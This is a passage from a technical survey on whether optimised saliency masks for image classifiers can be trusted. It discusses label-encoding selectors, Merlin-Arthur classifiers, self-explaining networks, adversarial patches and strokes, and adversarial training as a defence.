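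In an unshuffled photograph, terms that favour the wrong label may also lie next to each other, for example where there is a second animal. An interval of 772 inputs could then fit entirely inside that area and support the wrong label. In real networks, a mask's edges can also create features, which can't happen in a linear model with a fill of zero.

### Why very small masks are less safe

The second condition in the theorem sets a minimum length, so a limit on size can work against soundness. In the example with 60% favourable terms, about 20,000 single inputs support the wrong label. Among intervals of 10 inputs, about 8,300 have a majority for the wrong label. The number is still about 800 for intervals of 100 inputs, and it falls to almost none only when the intervals are several times longer. A single input can also support the correct label, so a search for the smallest mask would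 succeed as easily for the wrong label as for the correct one.

Halving the margin quadruples the required interval length. A classifier with a small margin therefore needs a larger mask before the mask's label is informative, regardless of the object's size.

An area penalty tends to make the search shrink a mask until it only just supports its label. The theorem suggests the opposite precaution, a minimum mask size. Gupta and colleagues don't report soundness for each mask size, so their experiments can't show what that minimum would be for a real network.

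A minimum mask size would exclude some real evidence, such as a backdoor trigger of a few pixels or a single calcification in a mammogram. For evidence that small, a researcher can still check whether other small regions of the picture support other labels equally strongly. A mask over the calcification is informative if no other spot of that size changes the model's answer, but not if many small regions support other labels just as well.

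### A label hidden in the choice of pixels

So far, the classifier was fixed before the search for a mask began. If a selector network and a predictor network train together, the selector's choice of pixels can encode the label. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani and colleagues, 2021) shows this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

A method called L2X learned to reveal a single pixel of each digit, and its predictor was right 96.0% of the time. To confirm that the information came from the choice of pixel, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on digits from which they removed each pixel with probability one half. Because these masks were random, EVAL-X could not learn to infer the label from the choice of pixels. Given L2X's single pixels, it was right 11.4% of the time, about the rate for guessing.

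That figure slightly overstates the case, because the evaluator was trained on half-visible digits, and almost none of those images had only one visible pixel. But other methods that showed more pixels also lost much of their accuracy. INVASE fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. Jethani and colleagues' own method, REAL-X, fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. It trains the predictor on random masks from the start, so the predictor cannot learn the selector's code.

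They repeated the test on chest X-rays, half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57. This suggests that selections that work only as a code are also less useful to doctors, who don't know the code.

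A selector can also use evidence that it leaves out of the mask. In one artificial dataset, ten numbers feed two formulas, and an eleventh number decides which formula produces the label. The selector can use the eleventh number to reveal only the inputs of the right formula, without revealing the number itself. The predictor can then identify the formula from which inputs are visible. Across three such datasets, the methods that train the selector and predictor together revealed the deciding number in 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X always did.

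Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition of the problem. An explanation encodes the label if the choice of pixels still helps to predict the label once their values are known. With $S$ for the selected pixels and $x_S$ for their values, this means

$$p(c \mid x_S,\ \text{the method selected } S) \ne p(c \mid x_S).$$

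L2X's single pixels fit this definition, because the choice of pixel predicts the digit far better than the pixel's value does.

A mask search on a fixed classifier has no second network that could learn such a code. It can still use shapes that the classifier already responds to, like the artificial barn Kolek and colleagues found, and the label then comes from the mask's outline. In both cases, searching for a mask that produces a wrong label can expose the problem. If L2X selected the pixel that stands for "three" on a picture of a seven, its predictor would output "three".

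### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

A classifier can also be trained against this kind of deception. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a system with a classifier called Arthur and two selectors, Merlin and Morgana. Arthur sees only a small part of the picture. Merlin picks a part meant to lead Arthur to the correct label, and Morgana picks one meant to lead it to the wrong label. Arthur isn't told which selector picked the part, and may answer "don't know".

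Their illustration uses pictures of boats and islands, all with sea and sky. Merlin and Arthur could agree that Merlin will show sea for a boat and sky for an island. Arthur would always be right, although neither sea nor sky distinguishes the classes. But Morgana can show Arthur the sky in a picture of a boat, and Arthur would answer "island". To avoid such mistakes, Arthur has to stop answering when shown only sea or sky, and Merlin has to show the boat.

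Completeness and soundness are error rates over the dataset here, not ratios of probabilities for one picture. In the worse of the two classes, let $\epsilon_c$ be the share of pictures on which Merlin fails to get the correct answer from Arthur, and $\epsilon_s$ the share on which Morgana gets the wrong one. The quality of Merlin's selections is their average precision, the probability that another picture containing the same selected part belongs to the same class. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

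$$\text{precision} \ge 1-\epsilon_c-\frac{(\kappa/\alpha)\,\epsilon_s}{1-\epsilon_c+(\kappa/\alpha)\,\epsilon_s/B},$$

where $B$ is the ratio between the sizes of the larger and the smaller class. Here $\alpha$ measures how often Morgana finds a misleading part that Merlin could have used, relative to Merlin's own success. The number $\kappa$, called the asymmetric feature correlation, measures how much more tightly a set of parts is bunched together in one class than in the other.

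The bound depends heavily on these two numbers. Suppose the classes are equally large, Merlin fails on 5% of pictures and Morgana succeeds on 2%. If $\kappa/\alpha$ is 1, the precision is at least 0.93. The bound falls to 0.78 if the ratio is 10, and to 0.27 if it is 100, which is below the 0.5 expected from random guessing between two classes.

An artificial dataset shows why $\kappa$ matters. The first class has six pictures with one fruit each, all different, and one picture with six different fish. The second class has six pictures with one of those fish each, and one picture with all six fruits. Every fruit and every fish appears once in each class, so seeing one gives no information about the class, and the precision is 0.5. Merlin can still show a fruit for the first class and a fish for the second. Morgana can exploit this only in the two crowded pictures, so the error rates are just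 1 in 7. The value of $\kappa$ is 6, and the theorem gives a lower bound of 0.36 on the precision.

Nobody can yet calculate $\kappa$ for complex datasets, but it can't exceed the number of parts that a selector could choose from one picture. If a part is a rectangle of fixed size, that number is roughly the number of pixels. If a part can be any set of pixels, it is about $2^d$. This separately supports the counting argument for clustered masks, although a $\kappa$ near 50,000 would still make the guarantee worthless. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ are moderate. They suspect, but have not proved, that Merlin would have difficulty finding a set of parts with a large $\kappa$ even if the dataset contained one.

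They tested the bound on pairs of handwritten digits, where they could count how many other pictures contained the same selected pixels. The bound was always below the measured precision, as it should be, and close to it for large masks. It dropped sharply for very small masks, partly because Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the two classes, so these masks were the hardest to certify in this setting too.

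Their other experiment uses census data. They trained a system to accept only men. Merlin showed Arthur one item from each person's record and was penalised for showing the person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin showed "education" for men and "working hours" for women, and Arthur could still discriminate using this code. When they required soundness of at least 90%, Merlin showed sex again despite the penalty. With a heavier penalty Merlin hid it, but accuracy fell to 45%.

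For this dataset, they first removed marital status and relationship, which are strongly correlated with sex. If these items remain, Merlin can show them instead, and even perfect soundness would not prevent this, because the correlation is in the data. The guarantee also applies only to two classes and to a classifier trained in this three-way game, so it does not cover masks for an existing hospital network. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) extends the approach to larger problems by having Merlin and Morgana select concepts instead of pixels, but it still relies on the two-class theory.

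### Networks trained to explain themselves

Another way to make a mask reliable is to vary the hidden pixels during training. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, train a single network to output both a label and a set of sufficient pixels. Its loss has three parts, for the correct label, for keeping the label when the other pixels change, and for the size of the set. In the strictest version, an adversarial attack chooses the changes. With $S$ for the selected pixels, the label must stay the same for every picture $z$ such that

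$$z_u = x_u \text{ for } u \in S, \qquad |z_u-x_u| \le 0.12 \text{ for all other pixels.}$$

On ImageNet, the selected sets contained on average 0.46% of a picture's pixels, or about 230, and withstood the attack for 80.88% of the pictures. The network's accuracy was 4.7 percentage points lower than after ordinary training. On handwritten digits, the sets contained 1.42% of the pixels and withstood the attack 99.28% of the time, and accuracy did not fall.

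The unselected pixels can move by only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the network still receives most of the picture. If a network were completely robust to changes of that size, the empty set would pass the test. A small set may therefore show only that training has made the network robust. It doesn't establish that the network could recognise the object from those 230 pixels alone.

A second version for handwritten digits replaces the unselected pixels with random values, which does remove the rest of the picture. The selected sets then contain only 0.65% of the pixels, or about five, and they keep the label 99.11% of the time. Five pixels can hardly outline a digit, and the same network learns both to choose the pixels and to read them, so a code like L2X's is a plausible explanation. The loss does not discourage such a code, because the network is never trained to select pixels that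 support a wrong label. Bassan and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete even for a fixed fill, so no practical method can guarantee that its mask is the smallest.

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) combines joint training with limits on mask shape. One network produces a mask, and noise with the same average and spread as the picture fills the hidden part. A classifier learns from both the masked and the complete picture. The training objective pushes mask values towards 0 and 1 and penalises total variation. On ImageNet, the classifier was right on 68.02% of masked pictures and 69.76% of complete ones, compared with 70.22% for an ordinary network.

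They conclude that the kept regions are causally sufficient for the prediction. The classifier receives only the masked picture, but that picture includes the mask's outline, and the mask network has seen the complete picture. The mask network could therefore pass the label to the classifier through the outline. Total variation would heavily penalize a code of single pixels, but it would allow a code based on the position or shape of a large region. In their ablation on CIFAR-100, removing the smoothness term barely changed the accuracy on masked pictures, which was 67.33% without the term and 67.19% with it.

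Formby and colleagues report no test with wrong labels, and they would learn little from the usual one. Their network makes one mask before classification, so like Phang and colleagues' network it would get a high soundness score even though it makes no mask to support any other label. An evaluator trained on random masks would be more informative, as would a second mask network trained to mislead the classifier. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) optimises soft preservation masks and describes them as compact sets of pixels that are sufficient for the prediction, but warns against reading them as maps of how important each pixel is.

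## Compact perturbations that still fool classifiers

Attacks that require a compact perturbation still often fool classifiers. Researchers limit a mask's size, sharpness and clustering because they expect adversarial patterns to be faint and spread across the picture. The pattern that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon fits this description, but that attack did not favor compact patterns.

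### Patches

A single altered pixel is as small and as connected as a perturbation can be. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) cites an attack that fooled a classifier on most of the 32 by 32 pictures tried by changing one pixel in each. But *Structured Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) notes that one-pixel attacks succeed much less often on ImageNet photographs than attacks that may alter many pixels.

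Brown and colleagues used a larger patch that they could print as a sticker. The VGG16 network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they placed the sticker near the banana, the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence. They had optimised the patch over many photographs, positions, angles and sizes, so it also works in scenes it was not made for. The blog review *Adversarial patch* (2018), which shares the paper's title, reports that such patches are very successful when they cover only 10% of the picture. A photograph of a real toaster was much less effective as a patch. Brown and colleagues suggest that a classifier that can give only one label learns to pick the most salient item in the picture, and that the patch is more salient to the network than any real object.

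A patch can be smaller if it only has to work on one picture, and an optimised mask also only has to work on one. *LaVAN* (2018) reports patches that cover at most 2% of the picture and none of the main object, yet make the network give a wrong label with very high confidence.

That attack used the network's internals, but a patch can also succeed without them. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an attack that sees only the network's output and may query it 10,000 times per picture. In tests on 500 ImageNet photographs and three networks, one connected patch covering about 2% of the picture changed the label 91.8% to 94.4% of the time, depending on the network. It produced a wrong label chosen in advance only 17.8% to 30.8% of the time. At 1% of the picture, the rates were 86.2% to 92.4% for any wrong label and 9.2% to 16.6% for a chosen one.

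A patch of this kind is small, has a sharp edge and forms one region, so a perturbation can meet all three limits and still be adversarial. Smaller patches are weaker, though, especially when the attack has to produce a chosen label.

These figures may overstate how dangerous stickers are in practice. *REAP* (2023) tested patches on images of more than 14,000 traffic signs with realistic angles and lighting, and found that success in simpler digital tests didn't predict success under those conditions. This problem affects saliency masks less, because a program applies them digitally, with exact alignment and no change in lighting.

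### Grouped pixels, limited regions and smooth patterns

Xu and colleagues built clustering into the attack itself. They divide the picture into small square groups of pixels, 13 by 13 for ImageNet, and penalise the perturbation $\delta$ by

$$\sum_G \|\delta_G\|_2,$$

where $\delta_G$ is the part of the perturbation inside group $G$. The sizes are not squared, so even a slight change to an untouched group has a noticeable cost. The search therefore concentrates its changes in a few groups and leaves the others alone.

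The tests targeted nine randomly chosen wrong labels for each of 100 ImageNet photographs, and every attack succeeded. On average, the grouped attack altered about 52,000 colour values per picture, compared with 263,000 for a standard attack. But its largest change to any value was 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.030. Trimming the standard perturbation to the same number of altered values left only 6.7% of the attacks working. Grouped perturbations could therefore fool the network, but grouping had to be part of the search from the start.

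The grouped perturbations also agreed better with the network's class activation maps, which mark the regions that count most towards a label. On 500 ImageNet examples, 77% of the grouped perturbation's strength lay in the marked regions, compared with 65% for the standard attack. In one example, the perturbation that made a network classify an ostrich as a "unicycle" followed the shape of a unicycle's frame. Clustering made that perturbation easier to interpret, but it revealed a feature of the wrong label.

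*Fooling Object Detectors* (Zhang, Wang and Ruan, 2020) describes an attack for a competition that limited the size and clustering of changes. The attack could change at most 2% of the pixels, in at most ten connected regions, and it aimed to stop two object detectors from finding anything in a photograph. The paper reports competition scores rather than a success rate, so its result can't be compared directly with the others. Many of the altered regions lay on meaningful parts of objects, such as a horse's eye. This is weak evidence about what the detectors relied on, because the attack used a gradient heat map to choose the regions.

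The competition's other leading entries suggest that counting regions is a poor way to limit an attack. Zhang and colleagues found that thin lines affected the detectors more than blocks did and used fewer pixels. They suspect this is because a line passes through the fields of view of more of the network's filters. A line is a single connected region, so a limit on the number of regions does little to restrict it. Total variation penalises a line much more heavily than a square block of the same area.

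A compact perturbation can also change predictions elsewhere in the image. Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, attacked networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Perturbing less than 1% of the image, outside the cars and pedestrians, could make these networks mislabel the cars and pedestrians. An older network that used little context was barely affected, while more accurate networks that used more of the scene were more vulnerable. A compact deletion mask on a building might therefore lower the score for "car" through the same long-range connections that let the network use real context.

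Requiring a perturbation to be smooth weakens an attack but doesn't rule it out. In the earlier linear example, each of the 50,176 pixels affects the score by 1 in a random direction. If an attacker moves every pixel by the same step and chooses up or down separately for each one, all 50,176 effects add up. If the pattern has to be constant within each 8 by 8 patch, most of the effects in a patch cancel, leaving an average of about 6.4 out of 64, or about 5,000 across all 784 patches. The coarse pattern is a tenth as strong, so it needs steps ten times as large, for instance 0.07 instead of 0.007. Hiding a pixel completely often changes it by more than 0.07. In real networks, neighbouring pixels often have similar effects, so less cancels and the coarse pattern is relatively stronger.

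### Covering part of the picture with a plain shape

Most of these attacks can give the altered pixels any colour, whereas a mask can only move them towards the fill, so their success rates probably overstate what a compact mask can do. The word "occlusion" can be misleading, because the "rectangular occlusion attack" in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) fills its rectangle with arbitrary noise.

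Covering part of a picture with one solid colour is a much closer match, because it amounts to a deletion mask with a flat fill. *OccRob* (2023), which presents a way to verify that a network withstands occlusion, cites earlier studies in which single-colour shapes caused misclassification.

In *PatchAttack*, Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) placed three grey rectangles of any size on a photograph and penalised the area covered. They describe this attack as powerful when any wrong label counts, but it failed to produce a chosen label. They attribute the failure to plain rectangles removing information without adding any. They also mention very low success rates for plain patches, presumably for chosen labels, even when the patches covered more than 70% of the picture. Filling the patches with textures typical of the wrong class raised the success rate above 99%. These textured patches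 covered about 3% of the picture when any wrong label counted, and less than 10% on average for a chosen label.

This suggests that masks with a flat fill and few pieces can't support an arbitrary label, which is reassuring. It is less informative about deletion masks, which only have to lower a score. A grey rectangle may change the label by covering the object, as a good deletion mask should. A mask that produces a chosen wrong label is stronger evidence of an artefact, because there is no particular reason for covering a dog to make the network predict "limousine".

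The *STROKE* attack shows that plain shapes can produce chosen labels if there are enough of them. It covers parts of the picture with solid-coloured strokes 1 or 2 pixels wide. The strokes are 24 pixels long when the aim is any wrong label and 6 pixels long when the aim is a chosen one. The table compares the strokes with the single connected patch, which can have any content. Each range covers the same three networks at 10,000 queries.

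| Attack | Approximate share of picture | Any wrong label | Chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch with any content | 1% | 86.2–92.4% | 9.2–16.6% |
| Plain strokes | 1% | 92.8–100% | 31.8–71.8% |
| One patch with any content | 2% | 91.8–94.4% | 17.8–30.8% |
| Plain strokes | 2% | 95.2–100% | 43.0–80.0% |

The strokes did better even though they had no texture of their own. Yang and colleagues' explanation probably holds for three rectangles but not for dozens of strokes, whose edges can together form a new texture or outline. The comparison has some weaknesses. The attack controls the average area over a batch, so the strokes may cover more than the stated share of some pictures. The strokes can also vary in colour, unlike a flat fill. Without access to gradients, it is harder to find good content for a patch than good positions for strokes.

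Still, the result supports a limit on clustering when the fill is plain. In the linear example, 21 strokes of 24 by 1 pixels cover about 1% of the picture. Each can be placed horizontally or vertically in about 90,000 positions, and the best 21 together lower the score by roughly 350. A single block of 22 by 23 pixels covers about the same area but lowers the score by at most about 105. The strokes have 1,050 neighbouring pairs along their edges, and the block has 90. With a penalty of 0.5 per pair, the strokes' total penalty of 525 exceeds the drop in score, while the block's penalty of 45 can be smaller than the drop it produces.

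A total variation penalty would therefore remove much of the strokes' advantage, but it would still allow a compact shape that happens to fool the network. A more varied fill, such as another photograph, would give such a shape more ways to do so.

### Adversarial perturbations that settle on the object

An attack can also produce a compact pattern without any limit on its shape. Elliott and his colleagues start with an ordinary adversarial perturbation and penalise the changes it causes inside the network. They minimise

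$$(M(x')-T)^2 + \lambda'\sum_l \|h_l(x')-h_l(x)\|^2 + \lambda\|x'-x\|^2,$$

where $M$ is the original class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and $T$ is a negative target, so that reaching it changes the label. The vector $h_l$ holds the activations of layer $l$. The middle term makes it expensive to exploit directions in which the network greatly amplifies a small change. To turn the result into a saliency map, they measure how much each pixel changed and usually blur the map.

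The table shows the effect of the middle term. The deletion and insertion scores are for maps without blur.

| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation error (lower is better) | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 81.2% | 85.1% |

The insertion score is the most informative of the four because adversarial masks tend to do badly on it. The improvement suggests that the marked regions contain content the classifier can use. The localisation result may be slightly too favourable, since the researchers used half of the test images to choose which layers to penalise.

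Even without the penalty, the perturbation's highest point fell on the right object 81.2% of the time, while always pointing at the centre scored 69.6%. Xu and colleagues' standard attack also put most of its strength in regions that mattered for the original label. Adversarial perturbations therefore tend to fall on the object more than the maypole example suggests, and a mask that lies on the object can still be adversarial.

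Elliott and his colleagues argue that their perturbations are counterfactual explanations, in the same sense as the statement "you would have got the loan if your income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000" is one for a rejected applicant.

However, the loan applicant can understand what would have to change, while a person looking at the altered photograph can't see any change. Elliott and his colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations are still imperceptible, and that slight changes to many pixels can still change a network's answer. These perturbations are adversarial by the definition based on human judgement. They can show where the classifier is sensitive, but not which visible property it relied on there. The regularised attack on mammograms has the same limitation when it places a noise-like pattern on a lesion.

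The highlighted location can be misleading too. In the failed examples, the maps highlighted children near a tricycle, the pipes of a rain barrel and people in front of a mountain. The classifier may really use some of these as evidence, since children often appear with tricycles, but the perturbation alone isn't enough to tell.

### Changing the classifier instead of the mask

Researchers can try to remove a network's sensitivity to small changes with adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarially perturbed pictures with their correct labels. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) explains why this also makes gradient heat maps sparser.

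Let $g_i$ be the rate at which the network's error changes with input $i$. If an attack can change each input by at most $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is small, the largest increase in the error is approximately

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\sum_i g_i\delta_i = \varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|,$$

because the worst attack moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the error. Training against this attack therefore has nearly the same effect as penalising the sum of the absolute gradients. Such a penalty tends to push many small gradients to zero, which leaves fewer marked pixels in the heat map.

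Gong and colleagues use the same reasoning to encourage clustering. If the attack's limit applies to each patch of pixels as a whole, the penalty becomes $\varepsilon\sum_G\|g_G\|_2$. This has the same form as Xu and colleagues' penalty on perturbations, but it applies to the network's gradients. It favours heat maps that mark a few whole patches, and may also make the maps more connected.

Making the classifier sparse in this way has drawbacks. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared ordinary and adversarial training on three image datasets. It measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when every pixel has the same importance and close to 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of it. The figures are for simple gradient maps.

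| Pictures | Gini index, ordinary → adversarial training | Accuracy, ordinary → adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) | 0.54 → 0.74 | 89.9% → 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 90.9% → 80.5% |
| Imagenette | 0.51 → 0.53 | 96.3% → 70.8% |

The gain in sparsity was large on the small images but almost disappeared on Imagenette, where accuracy fell most. Adversarial training made the maps more stable when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to an image, but less stable on all three datasets by a measure that compares changes in the map with changes in the network's output. It barely changed the simple gradient maps' scores on a faithfulness test that removes the marked pixels.

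Bhusal and colleagues recovered some of the maps' lost stability, with little loss of sparsity, by adding a blur to one of the network's internal layers during adversarial training. They asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps from the three kinds of network on a scale from 1 to 5. For the statement "I trust the model's classification", the average rating was 2.02 after ordinary training, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 with the added blur. The networks with higher ratings were about ten percentage points less accurate on the study's datasets, so the ratings reflect how convincing the maps looked more than how reliable the classifiers were.

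Adversarial training would plausibly make optimised masks less adversarial too, but Bhusal and colleagues' results don't establish this because they tested only gradient maps. Their training covers only small changes, at most 1/255 of the brightness scale per value on Imagenette, while hiding a pixel can change a value by a hundred times as much. Brown and colleagues warned that defences against small perturbations might not stop patches, and Yang and colleagues' textured patches defeated a leading defence of that kind. As with any retraining, the masks would also explain only the new classifier.

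Explanations can also help defend a classifier without changing it. *Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that breaks a network's internal activity into recurring visual patterns, called concepts, and ranks them by their influence on the label. For each of the two highest-ranked concepts, it blurs the 5% of pixels that activate the concept most strongly. This defense doesn't require knowing the size or position of an adversarial patch.

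They tested this on Imagenette pictures where a patch had changed the network's answer. The blur restored the correct answer for 94.4% of pictures with patches covering 1% of the area, and for about 96% with patches covering 2% or 3%. They did not test patches designed to evade the defence, and acknowledge that an attacker who knew about it might manipulate the concepts too. Like a backdoor trigger, an adversarial patch actually causes the label, so a map that marks it is correct.

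On unaltered pictures, the same blur left the network's answer unchanged 97.9% of the time, even though it covered the regions ranked as most influential. These pictures evidently contained enough other evidence for the same answer, whereas the effect of a patch depended on one small area. Imagenette has only ten easily distinguished classes, and a blur leaves some content visible, so the difference between patched and unaltered pictures may be smaller with other datasets or masking methods. Still, it is a reason to check any tiny deletion mask that changes a confident answer while leaving most of the object visible.
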